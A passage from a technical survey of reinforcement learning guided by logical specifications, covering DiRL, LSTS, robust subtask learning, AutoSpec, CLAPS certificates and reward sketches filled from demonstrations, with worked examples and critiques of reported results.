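4. Train a policy for each outgoing edge from those states, estimate its success probability by sampling, and record the new path. Then return to step 1.

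With illustrative success probabilities, the nine-room search runs as follows:

| Vertex processed | Cost from start | Edges trained | Success probability | Edge cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | start → S₁ | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| | | start → S₂ | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| S₂ | 0.051 | S₂ → S₃ | 0 | ∞ |
| S₁ | 0.105 | S₁ → S₃ | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| S₃ | 0.33 | none, search ends | | |

The search processes S₂ first, as a myopic learner would, because the agent is more likely to reach it. The edge out of S₂ turns out to be impossible, but S₁ is still available, so the search continues from there. It returns the path start → S₁ → S₃, which succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

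In this case DiRL trains all four edges, so waiting to train each edge until the search reaches it saves nothing. If the policy for start → S₂ had succeeded only half the time, the distance to S₂ would have been 0.69, more than the 0.33 for S₃, and the search would have ended before training any policy from S₂.

DiRL can train the policy for each edge with any standard learning algorithm. The basic reward is 1 for reaching the next region safely and 0 otherwise. The experiments use a shaped version in which each step earns the numerical score of the target predicate, plus a penalty when the score of the safety predicate is negative. This shaping can still mislead a policy, but the edge's weight in the search is computed from counted successes, so a badly trained edge gets a high weight and the search may choose another path.

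At run time, the agent follows the policy for the first edge until it enters the next region, then switches to the next policy. Its only extra memory is its position on the path.

### The guarantee

Theorem 4.2 says that if DiRL returns a path ρ with total cost c(ρ), the resulting policy satisfies

$$\Pr[\zeta \models \varphi] \;\ge\; e^{-c(\rho)}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.72. The proof uses runs in which each policy safely reaches its region and hands over at the first opportunity. Each success probability is measured from the states where the earlier policies end, so the probability of such a run equals the product of the edge probabilities. The result is an inequality because other runs may also satisfy the specification, for instance by accidentally completing a different path in the graph.

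This bound holds in environments with random transitions, unlike SPECTRL's guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy. SPECTRL's shaped reward wrongly ranked the reckless policy above the careful one. If the two policies were edges in DiRL's graph, the careful one would have a weight of 0.105 and the reckless one an infinite weight.

The theorem gives a minimum success rate for the returned policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen path is the best one. Dijkstra's algorithm guarantees the shortest path when edge weights are fixed. Here, an edge's weight depends on the states the agent starts from, which depend on the route taken to reach that edge. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe their processing order as an effective heuristic. The bound also uses true probabilities, while the algorithm has only estimates from samples.

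### Results in the rooms and on the robot arm

The comparison includes five other methods. SPECTRL and TLTL are the reward-based methods from the 2019 experiments. QRM (Q-learning for reward machines) learns a separate value function for each state of a reward machine, and HRM is a hierarchical variant. Jothimurugan and colleagues wrote the reward machines for both by hand, with continuous rewards, and also ran versions that reuse each experience for other machine states. They gave R-AVI, a hierarchical algorithm that plans over regions, the same regions and graph as DiRL. Because DiRL trains on short episodes of a single subtask, they gave the baselines longer episodes, in proportion to the longest path in the graph.

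In the room environments, the state is a position in the plane and the action is a speed and direction. Each edge policy is a network with two hidden layers of 30 neurons. In the nine-room building, most methods did reasonably well on "S₁ or S₂" and on "S₁, avoiding the obstacle". When the task continued from "S₁ or S₂" to S₃, every baseline failed except R-AVI. When the obstacle was added on the way to S₁, R-AVI also failed, but DiRL still learned the task.

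A larger building with 16 rooms tests how the methods scale. The tasks consist of segments, each of which asks the agent to reach the diagonally opposite corner of a rectangle of rooms by way of either remaining corner. In the 2023 dissertation, Jothimurugan lists the number of edges for each task:

| Task | Segments | Edges in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | half | 2 |
| φ₂ | 1 | 4 |
| φ₃ | 2 | 8 |
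| φ₄ | 3 | 12 |
| φ₅ | 4 | 16 |

No baseline scaled beyond φ₂. DiRL learned good policies for all five tasks, both with every door open and with many doors blocked, which left fewer working routes. The results are averages over ten runs.

The number of training steps DiRL needed to reach a given success rate grew roughly linearly with the number of edges. For success rates of 40%, 60% and 80%, it averaged about 3 million or fewer, even with 16 edges. Part of this growth is unavoidable because every trained edge gets the same number of episodes. More informatively, the number of episodes per edge did not have to rise steeply. A complete path through φ₅ has eight edges, so an overall success rate of 80% requires a success rate of about 97% on each edge.

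The robot-arm experiments use *Fetch-Pick-And-Place*, a simulated arm and a block on a table. The state has 25 dimensions, including the positions of the gripper and block, and the action has four. The basic task is

*NearObj; HoldingObj; LiftedObj; ObjAt[g],*

where each name stands for "achieve" that predicate and g is a random goal location. "HoldingObj" is a geometric test: the gripper must be close to the block and open about as wide as the block. A second task fixes the goal location, and a third adds a choice between two pairs of locations that the block must visit in order. DiRL learned all three tasks, though the one with a choice took longer. SPECTRL, QRM and HRM were ineffective on all of them. Their learning curves cover only a few hundred thousand steps at most, so the experiment shows that DiRL learns much faster without settling whether the others would eventually succeed.

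### How much comes from splitting and how much from planning

DiRL differs from its competitors both in training subtasks separately and in choosing among paths. The graph for the basic robot-arm task is a single chain, so there are no paths to choose among, and DiRL's advantage there has to come from how it trains the subtasks. Having several networks isn't enough to explain the advantage, since SPECTRL also has one per monitor state. But SPECTRL doesn't give each network a separate goal or train the networks in an order where each one starts from where the previous one finishes.

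R-AVI, the only baseline that plans over the graph, was also the only one to learn the nine-room task with a dead end at S₂, which is evidence that planning helps. But this task is both longer and harder to plan than plain "S₁ or S₂", so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effects of length and planning difficulty.

Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute the gap between DiRL and R-AVI on larger tasks to repeated training. R-AVI trains each edge many times from different starting distributions, while DiRL trains each edge at most once. Splitting the task and planning don't explain the gap, because both algorithms do both.

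Splitting the task is enough to explain DiRL's gains on chains, and planning seems to matter where an easy first step doesn't lead to the goal. The published results don't show how much each contributes on tasks that need both, because no experiment runs DiRL without its planner, for example by training along a randomly chosen path.

### LSTS: letting progress decide what to train

DiRL gives each edge a fixed training budget, set by the user. In the nine-room example, it uses the full budget on S₂ → S₃ before determining that the edge never succeeds. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Wright and colleagues, 2024) reduces this waste with an algorithm called LSTS, which uses the same graphs but trains in short bursts and moves on when an edge shows little promise.

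The first test is a two-key version of the key-and-door task. The agent has to collect either key, open the door and reach the goal without touching lava. Key 1 is much farther from the door than key 2, but this difference can't be seen from the graph alone.

LSTS divides the work between two learners. The student is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with one policy per subtask. The teacher chooses which subtask the student practises next, and keeps a value Q[e] for each subtask that is currently available. At the start, the available subtasks are "get key 1" and "get key 2", both with value 0. The teacher usually picks the subtask with the highest value and occasionally picks one at random. After a short burst of practice with average return g, it updates

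$$Q[e] \leftarrow \alpha\, g + (1-\alpha)\, Q[e].$$

If α = 0.1 and the student averages 0.3 on key 2 and 0 on key 1, their values become 0.03 and 0, and key 2 gets most of the next bursts. Because α stays constant, old results count for less as the student improves.

A subtask counts as learned when its success rate reaches a threshold η and its returns have stopped changing. LSTS then adds the subtasks that start from the newly reached vertex and discards any subtasks that could only lead to a vertex the student can already reach. For instance, once the student can get key 2 and take it to the door, it doesn't need to learn to reach the door with key 1. Training ends when the student reaches a final vertex.

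In the nine-room example, this procedure would probably learn to reach S₂ first, as DiRL does. Returns on S₂ → S₃ would then stay at 0 while "reach S₁" remained available, so the teacher would shift most of the practice to S₁ without using up a fixed budget.

The two algorithms also optimise different things. DiRL looks for the path most likely to succeed, while LSTS tries to find an acceptable path with as little experience as possible. If a path through key 2 passes the threshold, LSTS will miss a slightly more reliable path through key 1. Shukla and colleagues suggest that occasionally practising discarded subtasks would allow the best policy to emerge in the long run. They also state that the final sequence of policies satisfies the specification with probability at least η. This may not hold if each subtask's success is measured from its own starting states, because three subtasks at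 0.95 would then give only 0.86 overall.

In the two-key grid, the averages over ten trials were:

| Method | Interactions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTS, continuing into the next subtask | 2.45 million | 0.95 |
| LSTS | 2.72 million | 0.96 |
| DiRL with a stopping rule | 4.06 million | 0.95 |
| DiRL | 5.47 million | 0.94 |
| QRM | 50 million | 0.05 |
| Three other baselines | 50 million | 0 |

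The three other baselines are learning from scratch, a reward-shaping method based on distance to the goal in the automaton, and a teacher-student method without a specification. Shukla and colleagues claim that LSTS reduces interactions "by orders of magnitude" compared with baselines that include DiRL. The table supports a large gap for the methods that failed after 50 million interactions, but LSTS needed about half as many interactions as DiRL. Roughly half of that saving comes from stopping training on an edge once it has converged, which is simpler than using a teacher. Adding this rule to DiRL reduced its total by 1.41 million interactions, and replacing this version with LSTS saved another 1.34 million.

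The version in the top row continues an episode after the student completes a subtask and uses the remaining steps to practise the next one. Ordinary LSTS resets the environment at that point, so the student has to repeat the subtasks it has already learned before it can practise the next one.

LSTS also learned faster than the improved DiRL on two simulated robots. On a wheeled robot that had to collect a key and reach a goal using only its own camera view, LSTS reached the target success rate about 2 million interactions sooner. On an arm that had to push two objects into place, it did so about 500,000 interactions sooner. In a search-and-rescue grid whose graph has 24 paths, LSTS reached 87% success after 8.61 million interactions, while the baselines reached at most 5% after 50 million. DiRL was not among those baselines, so this result doesn't show whether LSTS handles many alternative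 orders better than DiRL.

Researchers still build on both algorithms, and *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* uses them as its two base learners. Each algorithm trains its policies for one specification at a time. *SpecRLBench* (2026) compares methods that instead aim for a policy that can carry out new specifications written in linear temporal logic. One of them, GenZ-LTL, still divides a specification into subtasks, but it gives the policy the current subgoal as an input and works through a new specification one subgoal at a time.

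## Where learning by subtasks breaks down, and the repairs

Splitting a task makes each piece easier to learn, but the success rates of the pieces multiply. Ten subtasks that each succeed 95% of the time give an overall rate of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An overall rate of 95% requires each subtask to succeed about 99.5% of the time, which means failing a tenth as often.

Retrying helps where failure is harmless, but the agent can't retry after stepping onto a hazard that ends the run. If each of ten subtasks has a 95% chance of success, the agent completes all ten about 60% of the time. Allowing one retry of each failed subtask, with an independent 95% chance of success, raises that rate to about 97.5%. Both figures hold only if each 95% is the success rate from the states where the previous policy stops.

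### Subtasks that finish in a bad place

A policy can complete its subtask and still ruin the next one. In *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023) study this with a small simulated racing car. They train one policy for each of five track segments (straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right), and the policies should work on any track built from these segments. If each policy learns only to reach the end of its segment, the car may arrive in a state missing from the next policy's training. Extra training from such states solves that problem, but the car may also arrive close to a wall and facing it, where even a well-trained policy will struggle.

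DiRL handles unfamiliar starting states because it trains the policy for each edge starting from the states that earlier policies reach. It doesn't stop a policy from finishing in a bad state, because the reward for an edge ignores everything after the agent enters the target region. Suppose a fast policy reaches the door 95% of the time but leaves the agent where the next subtask succeeds only half the time. A careful policy reaches the door 90% of the time, and the next subtask then succeeds 90% of the time. DiRL's training for the first edge favours the fast policy, even though the agent completes both subtasks about 48% of the time with that policy and 81% of the time with the careful one.

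The repair is to value a finishing state by what the agent can still do from it. Let $V(s,\sigma')$ be the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts subtask σ′ in state s. Leaving aside a change of coordinates between segments, the value of finishing in s is

$$V_{\text{end}}(s) = \min_{\sigma'} V(s,\sigma').$$

This turns training into a game against an opponent who always picks the next subtask that the agent is worst placed to do. For example, suppose one finishing state is worth 8 if the next subtask is a left turn, 9 if it is a straight and 2 if it is a right turn, while another is worth 7, 7 and 6. The minimum is 2 for the first state and 6 for the second, so the policy learns to finish in the second.

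In the game, the opponent sees the car's state before choosing each segment, whereas the order of segments on a real track is fixed in advance. The policies' value in the game is therefore a lower bound on their value on the worst track. For environments with finitely many states and actions, Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues prove that a version of Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the game. For continuous environments, they provide an algorithm, ROSAC, and a variant, AROSAC, which trains the subtask policies in parallel.

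The experiments tested both algorithms on tracks of up to 25 segments and on sequences of up to five rooms, where each room has a left, a right and an upper exit. ROSAC performed somewhat better than AROSAC, and both beat all four baselines. DAgger is the most informative baseline because it collects starting states as AROSAC does but rewards each policy only for its own subtask. It could not carry out long sequences, so training from realistic starting states was not enough. In the rooms, its agent sometimes left through the left half of an exit, from where the right exit of the next room is hard to reach.

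Another test suggests that the worst-case value matters more than the opponent's choices during training. When random choices replaced the opponent's but the minimum stayed in the formula, ROSAC still learned good policies, though it needed more samples.

The trained policies did about equally well on random sequences and on sequences chosen by a search algorithm to make them fail. Jothimurugan and colleagues explain that with so few subtasks, a random sequence often contains a difficult pair. With fifty subtasks, random tests could miss the worst pairs. The method's caution also lowers performance when the next subtask is known, because a car about to turn left gains nothing from being ready to turn right. The user can reduce this loss by restricting the opponent to realistic tracks.

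An agent with a written specification usually knows what comes next. *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (Xu and Fekri, 2024) uses this knowledge in a method for tasks the agent has not seen before. In the paper's first example, a robot has to visit a red ball and then a blue one, and it needs a key from its starting room to open a door between two other rooms. A policy trained only to reach the red ball leaves the key behind, so the robot has to come back for it. No subtask fails, but the detour adds steps and could make the robot miss a deadline.

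Their planner encodes the current state as a vector and predicts how the vector would change after each possible next subgoal. It repeats this from each predicted state to build a tree of possible futures that follows the specification's graph. A graph neural network then passes information from the ends of the tree back to its root, where the planner chooses the next subtask and estimates the return for the whole remaining task. The policy that controls the robot receives both the subtask and the estimate, so it can learn to pick up the key on the way to the red ball.

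Xu and Fekri also address accidental completion. In their second example, reaching area *a* gives a reward of 1 and completes the task at once, while going to *b* and then *c* gives 10. An agent that crosses *a* on its way to *b* loses the larger reward, so each subtask in their method also requires the agent to avoid the competing subgoals.

They report faster learning and better solutions than earlier methods in three environments. But the estimates come from learned predictions, and errors can build up over many predicted subtasks. The tree can also become large because it has a separate branch for every path through the graph.

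Evidence from physical robots supports training from varied starting states. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) evaluates a robot on 13 tasks of two to five steps. A system that executed one subtask at a time made more progress on average than one fine-tuned on complete instructions. Fine-tuning on complete instructions mainly helped with familiar combinations. The paper attributes the advantage to both subtask-level execution and training from a wider range of starting states. However, average progress includes partial credit for unfinished runs, so it partly hides how errors compound across subtasks.

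### What DiRL's search can miss

DiRL looks for the path with the highest success probability, but the probability for an edge depends on how the agent got there. Take a robot with limited fuel and the specification

*(achieve A or achieve B); achieve door; achieve goal.*

Suppose the robot reaches the door 90% of the time through A and 85% of the time through B. The route through A uses more fuel, so the last subtask then succeeds only 50% of the time, against 90% after B. The best plan goes through B and succeeds with probability 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.77. When DiRL processes the door, it chooses the path through A because that path is more likely to reach the door, and it trains the last edge only from the states that this path produces. The resulting plan succeeds with probability 0.45. DiRL trains each edge at most once, so it never finds the better plan.

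The user can avoid this by writing the two routes out separately:

*(achieve A; achieve door; achieve goal) or (achieve B; achieve door; achieve goal).*

The same runs satisfy both specifications, but the longer one gives the graph two door vertices. DiRL therefore trains the last subtask once for each route and finds the better plan. Equivalent specifications can thus lead to different policies.

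DiRL also returns a single path for all runs. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start on either side of a wall, and can reach only S₁ from one side and only S₂ from the other. For the task "S₁ or S₂", any fixed path succeeds at most half the time, while an agent that chose its path after seeing its position could always succeed. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the DiRL paper and leave it to future work.

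They also assume that training can restart from any state the agent has already visited. Simulators usually allow this, but a physical robot can't jump back to the moment when it first held the key. They suggest instead running the policies learned so far until the agent reaches the required region, and starting again whenever it fails. If there are ten subtasks and each policy succeeds 95% of the time, the agent would need about 1.6 attempts on average to reach the last subtask, and would have to complete the first nine each time it practised the tenth.

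### Visiting places in any order

SPECTRL's grammar allows "and" only between predicates, although the DiRL paper describes the language in passing as supporting conjunctions of subtasks. *Achieve (A and B)* requires the agent to be at A and B at the same moment, which is impossible if they are different places. Whole tasks can be joined only by a semicolon or "or", so a user who wants the agent to visit five places in any order has to list the possible orders.

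Five places can be visited in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Even if orders with the same beginning share it, as in *achieve A; ((achieve B; …) or (achieve C; …))*, the text contains 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 325 "achieve" clauses. An automaton needs only 2⁵ = 32 states, one for each set of places the agent may have visited.

| Places | Possible orders | "Achieve" clauses with shared beginnings | Sets of visited places |
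|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 325 | 32 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 109,600 | 256 |

The user can write a more compact text by choosing which two places come first, listing the two orders for that pair, and then listing the orders for the other three. Each of the ten possible pairs needs 4 + 15 clauses, for a total of 190. This is still far more than 32, and the text is harder to read.

The extra clauses also increase the training work. The 325-clause version has a graph with 325 edges, and DiRL learns a separate policy for every edge its search reaches. Yet if the agent always starts in the same place, there are only 25 different trips, five from the start and 20 from one place to another.

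Linear temporal logic avoids the long text because its "and" can join whole formulas, so *Eventually A and Eventually B*, continued for all five places, needs only five clauses. A reward machine with 32 states can also express the task directly. Both still need memory that doubles with each added place, but they avoid handling each order separately, and the number of orders grows much faster.

### Regions that hide traps

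A specification can have the right structure and still be hard to learn because its regions are too coarse. In one nine-room example, the middle region the agent must visit overlaps with a trap. An agent that enters the trap completes its subtask but can never reach the goal from there. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* introduces AutoSpec, which uses the agent's failed and successful runs to repair such specifications.

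AutoSpec works on top of an algorithm such as DiRL or LSTS. When the policy for an edge succeeds less often than a threshold p, AutoSpec samples runs of that policy and tries four refinements in a fixed order:

1. **SeqRefine** changes the regions for the edge. It shrinks the target to the part that runs actually reached, and removes from the safe region the places where runs went wrong. For both steps it uses a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains a set of points.
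2. **AddRefine** collects the midpoints of successful runs and makes the region around them a waypoint. This splits the edge into two shorter subtasks.
3. **PastRefine** looks for a flat boundary that separates successful starting states from unsuccessful ones, and keeps only the successful side.
4. **OrRefine** adds a detour through another vertex that already leads to the same target.

After each attempt, AutoSpec trains a policy for the changed edge. If the policy passes the threshold, AutoSpec keeps the change and reruns the base algorithm on the new graph.

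Every refinement is sound, meaning that any run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one. For SeqRefine, this follows directly because the target and safe regions get smaller. For OrRefine, the new route must obey the original edge's safety condition throughout, so a run that takes it still completes the original subtask.

Separate tests of the refinements in nine-room environments gave these results with DiRL:

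| Refinement | Problem in the test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine, target region | part of the goal region is a trap | 15% | 85% |
| SeqRefine, safe region | the shortest route uses a dangerous passage | 30% | 75% |
| AddRefine | the route is too long for one policy | 20% | 90% |
| PastRefine | some starting states cannot lead to the goal | 40% | 80% |

In the OrRefine test, the direct path had a success rate of 0%, and a detour from one middle region to another made the task possible. These environments were built to contain the faults that the refinements repair, so the results show that each refinement can work but don't measure how often such faults occur in practice.

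A larger test used a building with 100 rooms and a task with two choices between intermediate regions. AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from near 0% to about 60%, but it failed with LSTS. The teacher in LSTS spread practice over many edges, and the policies for the later edges never succeeded, so AutoSpec had no successful runs from which to compute a refinement. AutoSpec therefore helps most when the base algorithm sometimes succeeds without it.

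In a second version of the building, each of five trials had randomly placed doors and regions. DiRL alone succeeded about 20% of the time. With AutoSpec, the success rate was about 60% according to the paper's main text, but plateaued at about 50% according to the appendix. The two also differ on the hardest transitions, where the main text reports an improvement from under 20% to over 90%, while the appendix reports 50–70% for the most common bottleneck. Computing time rose from about 240 seconds to 390 ± 42 seconds because AutoSpec trained four to seven additional edges per trial.

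Even 60%, the higher figure, is far below the 99% threshold used in the experiments. According to the paper, the threshold was deliberately set very high so that successive improvements would be visible. But the published algorithm keeps a refinement only if the changed edge passes the threshold, and none of the success rates in the table above do, so the experiments apparently used a looser rule. The overall rate is also low because it is the product of the success rates of the individual edges. A path in the 100-room task has four edges, so 60% overall corresponds to about 88% per edge.

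AutoSpec uses simple shapes, which can limit the repair. If successful runs reach a region on both sides of a pit, the convex hull of the points they reach includes the pit. According to the paper, AutoSpec can also fail to find a useful refinement even when one exists.

A more basic limit is soundness, which allows AutoSpec only to narrow the set of accepted runs. It does so to make the task easier to learn. If the user writes *achieve key; achieve goal* and forgets the hazard, a policy that crosses the hazard and survives may have a high success rate, so AutoSpec finds nothing to repair. It also can't loosen a specification that rejects runs the user would have accepted.

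### Certified success probabilities

DiRL and AutoSpec estimate success rates by counting successful runs. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* introduces CLAPS, an algorithm that instead proves a lower bound on the probability that the combined policies satisfy a SPECTRL specification.

For each edge, CLAPS learns a policy together with a certificate, a function V that assigns a number to each state. The certificate has to meet these conditions:

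- V is at most 1 in every state of the starting region, and it is never negative.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is greater than 1.
- Outside the target, V stays above some fixed positive number.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most λ, its expected value after one step is at most γ times its current value, where γ is less than 1.

V shrinks on average but cannot approach zero outside the target, so the agent will eventually reach either the target or an unsafe state. Reaching an unsafe state requires V to rise from at most 1 to at least λ. Because V shrinks on average, the probability of this is at most 1/λ, so the agent reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

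CLAPS improves this bound by using the fact that V cannot jump to λ at once. If the agent moves at most Δ per step and V changes by at most L per unit of distance, the climb takes at least about N = (λ − 1)/(LΔ) steps. With N rounded down, the bound becomes

$$\Pr[\text{reach the target safely}] \ge 1 - \frac{\gamma^N}{\lambda}.$$

For λ = 100, γ = 0.99, L = 5 and Δ = 0.1, this raises the guarantee from 99% to about 99.86%.

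CLAPS processes the vertices of the abstract graph in order and multiplies the bounds along each path. It skips the outgoing edges of any vertex whose bound is already below the user's required probability. Each edge's certificate covers every state in the edge's starting region, so it remains valid however the agent arrived there. This removes the path dependence that makes DiRL's search a heuristic, but a few bad starting states can lower the bound for the whole edge or prevent a proof.

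The CLAPS proof also requires the function that describes how the environment changes from one step to the next, including the distribution of random disturbances. A reinforcement learning agent normally lacks this information. The state space must be closed and bounded, and the dynamics must be continuous.

The experiments used a nine-room environment with random noise at every step. CLAPS could not certify a single policy for the whole task, and sample runs of such a policy sometimes hit a wall. After splitting the task into edges between rooms, with a limit of four hours per edge, CLAPS certified enough edges to form a complete three-edge path. It could not certify others, including one needed for the simplest route.

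The certified bounds for six of the edges range from 57.7% to 75.1%, so multiplying them quickly weakens the guarantee. Three edges at 75.1% would give only about 42%. Splitting can reduce the bound even for a short trip. CLAPS certified 57.7% for a single policy that goes from the starting room to the room two places along. Using two policies, with a stop in the room between, gives 75.1% × 71.4%, or about 54%.

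These are lower bounds, and the true success rates may be much higher. In the plotted runs along the certified path, the agent never entered an unsafe area.

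## Reward functions written as programs with values left open

SPECTRL users describe a task, and software works out the rewards. Designers who want to decide for themselves which events earn a reward, and under what conditions, can instead write a reward program, which takes a trajectory and returns rewards. Since the program reads everything that has happened so far, it can reward only the first of several pick-ups, or stop applying a penalty after ten repetitions.

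Choosing reward amounts is harder than choosing which events to reward. A designer may know that unlocking the door deserves a reward without knowing whether it should be 0.5 or 5. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021), the designer writes a reward sketch, a program that fixes the events and conditions but leaves holes for the amounts. A learning algorithm then fills the holes using expert demonstrations.

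### A sketch for the key-and-door task

Their first example is the *Door Key* grid, without the hazard. A function written by the designer labels each step with an event, such as "unlock door". The sketch has five holes, ?₁ to ?₅, and computes the reward for the latest step. In simplified notation:

```
reach goal     ->  ?1
unlock door    ->  ?2
close door     ->  0 if ?3 * (closings so far) + ?2 < 0, otherwise ?3
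pick up key    ->  0 if the agent has already unlocked the door, otherwise ?4
drop key       ->  0 if the agent has already unlocked the door, otherwise ?5
anything else  ->  0
```

The rule for closing the door limits the total penalty. If ?₂ = 1 and ?₃ = −0.1, each of the first ten closings reduces the reward by 0.1, and later ones carry no penalty. Zhou and Li added the limit because an agent in early training might otherwise learn to avoid the door permanently. The rule also puts holes inside a condition, so the total reward is not a weighted sum of the hole values, the form that many older methods for learning rewards require.

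### The pick-up-and-drop cycle

The penalty for dropping the key must be large enough to stop an agent from repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again for the reward. Suppose the designer fills the holes by hand, with 10 for reaching the goal, 2 for picking up the key and −1 for dropping it. Each cycle of picking up and dropping the key then earns 1, so fifty cycles earn 50, five times the reward for reaching the goal. The sketch also stops rewarding pick-ups once the agent has unlocked the door, which gives the agent a reason never to unlock it.

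The designer can rule out this cycle with a constraint on the holes:

$$?_4 + ?_5 \le 0.$$

If picking up the key gives a reward of 2, dropping it must now give a reward of −2 or less, so an agent that already holds the key cannot gain by dropping it and picking it up again. Potential-based shaping removes the gain from every loop at once, but this constraint covers only one loop, which the designer has to notice unless an automatic check finds it.

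One task can contain several loops. In *KeyCorridor*, a harder grid, the agent can carry only one object, so after unlocking the door it has to drop the key to pick up a ball. Zhou and Li's sketch rewards this drop, which creates a new loop with a key the agent no longer needs. They add a separate constraint for this loop.

The full list for *Door Key* has five constraints:

| Intention | Constraint |
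|---|---|
| Reaching the goal earns the most | no hole is larger than ?₁ |
| Dropping an unused key cancels the reward for picking it up | ?₄ + ?₅ ≤ 0 |
| Unlocking the door earns more than any event except the goal | ?₃, ?₄ and ?₅ are at most ?₂ |
| Closing the door never earns anything | ?₃ ≤ 0 |
| The penalty for closing the door is mild | ?₂ + ?₃ ≤ 0 |

Designers can get constraints wrong even though they are short and easy to read. The last inequality here seems to point the wrong way. With ?₂ = 1, it requires ?₃ to be −1 or lower, a severe penalty rather than a mild one. The limit in the sketch then cancels any penalty larger than 1 at the first closing, so closing the door usually carries no penalty. Reversing the inequality gives the effect Zhou and Li describe.

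### Filling the holes from demonstrations

A set of hole values is good, in this method, if it explains why the expert behaved as they did. Let $l$ be the sketch with its holes filled, and $l(\tau)$ the total reward it gives to a trajectory τ. Zhou and Li associate each filled program with a distribution over trajectories,

$$p(\tau \mid l) \propto p(\tau)\,e^{l(\tau)},$$

where $p(\tau)$ reflects how the environment behaves regardless of the agent's preferences. Each additional unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm looks for hole values under which this distribution resembles the demonstrations.

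The algorithm measures the resemblance by training a discriminator, which estimates whether a step came from the expert or the agent. A neural network gives the step a score $f$, the filled program gives it a reward $r$, and the estimated probability that the expert took the step is $e^f/(e^f+e^r)$. The algorithm chooses hole values with a sampler, a normal distribution whose mean and spread come from another small network. It can't adjust the holes directly by following a gradient, because a small change to a hole inside a condition may have no effect or may suddenly switch the reward.

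Training repeats five steps:

1. Run the agent's current policy and collect trajectories.
2. Fill the holes with the sampler's mean values, compute rewards for these trajectories, and use them to improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Draw 16 sets of hole values from the sampler and compute the rewards that each would have given to the same trajectories.
4. Train the discriminator to tell the demonstrations from the agent's trajectories.
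5. Adjust the sampler to favour hole values that make the discriminator confuse the two.

Each of the 16 filled programs implies its own distribution of trajectories, but training a new agent for each one would take far too long. The algorithm therefore reuses the trajectories from step 1 and reweights them, a technique known as importance sampling. Trajectory $\tau_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{l(\tau_i)}/\pi(\tau_i)}{\sum_j e^{l(\tau_j)}/\pi(\tau_j)},$$

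where $\pi(\tau_i)$ is the product of the probabilities that the policy gave to the actions in it. For example, suppose the policy was equally likely to choose the actions in two trajectories, and a filled program gives them total rewards of 1 and 3. Their weights are about 0.12 and 0.88. If the policy had favoured the better trajectory, the division by $\pi$ would reduce its weight to correct for that.

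Step 5 applies a large penalty whenever the sampler's mean violates a constraint, though individual samples may still violate the constraints. The mean becomes the final program, so the designer can check it with simple arithmetic.

### Results and transfer to larger grids

Zhou and Li tested the method on three tasks in which the environment gives a reward only at the end: *Door Key*, *KeyCorridor* and *ObstructedMaze*. In *ObstructedMaze*, balls block the locked doors and the keys are hidden in boxes. The agent sees at most the 7 × 7 squares in front of it. For each task, they learned a program using ten demonstrations from a small layout, then used it to train new agents in larger ones.

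| Task | Larger layouts | Fewest demonstrations without a clear loss in the small layout |
|---|---|---|
| *Door Key* | 16 × 16 grid | 1 |
| *KeyCorridor* | 10 × 10 and 16 × 16 grids | 1 |
| *ObstructedMaze* | nine rooms, up from two | 6 |

In all three tasks, agents trained with rewards from the filled programs needed fewer interactions to learn than agents trained with the environment's own reward, in both the small and the larger layouts. The comparison included AGAC, an exploration method that had the previous best results on the two harder tasks. GAIL and GAN-GCL, which learn a neural network reward from demonstrations, scored close to zero on *Door Key* and failed on *KeyCorridor*.

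These baselines had less help, since AGAC received neither the sketch nor the demonstrations, and GAIL and GAN-GCL received only the demonstrations. A more informative test keeps the sketch and its constraints but fills the holes at random. In the large *Door Key* grid, agents with three such random fillings still learned faster than agents with the default reward, though more slowly than with the learned values. The sketch and constraints therefore account for part of the gain. In *KeyCorridor*, the random fillings were worse than the default reward. In the nine-room maze, agents with random fillings started well but then tended to get worse. On these harder tasks, rewarding sensible events by the wrong amounts can be worse than giving no intermediate rewards.

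Without the constraints, the method learned the small *Door Key* grid only about as fast as an agent with the default reward.

### What demonstrations leave open

Zhou and Li note that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, has infinitely many solutions. If every demonstration in *Door Key* picks up the key once, unlocks the door and reaches the goal, each earns a total reward of ?₁ + ?₂ + ?₄. The values 10, 3 and 1 give the same total as 10, 2 and 2, although they may guide a learner differently. The expert also never drops an unused key in these demonstrations. The agent's own trajectories may contain such drops, so the discriminator can learn that they are untypical of the expert, but the size of the penalty remains uncertain.

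More demonstrations can't make up for an event that the sketch leaves out. If the grid contains the hazard square and the sketch has no rule for it, no choice of hole values can directly penalise stepping on it, even if the square is avoided in a thousand demonstrations. A neural network reward could in principle learn this avoidance. The sketch is less flexible but needs only a handful of demonstrations, and it relies on the designer to list everything that matters.

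Zhou and Li (2022) move the holes into an automaton in a follow-up, *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*. The automaton's transitions can test counts over the whole trajectory, such as how many doors the agent has opened. One design subtracts the reward earned by opening doors from the reward for finding the key, so the agent receives part of the reward earlier but the total does not increase. If finding the key is worth 1 and the agent has already earned 0.4 by opening doors, it receives 0.6 when it finds the key.

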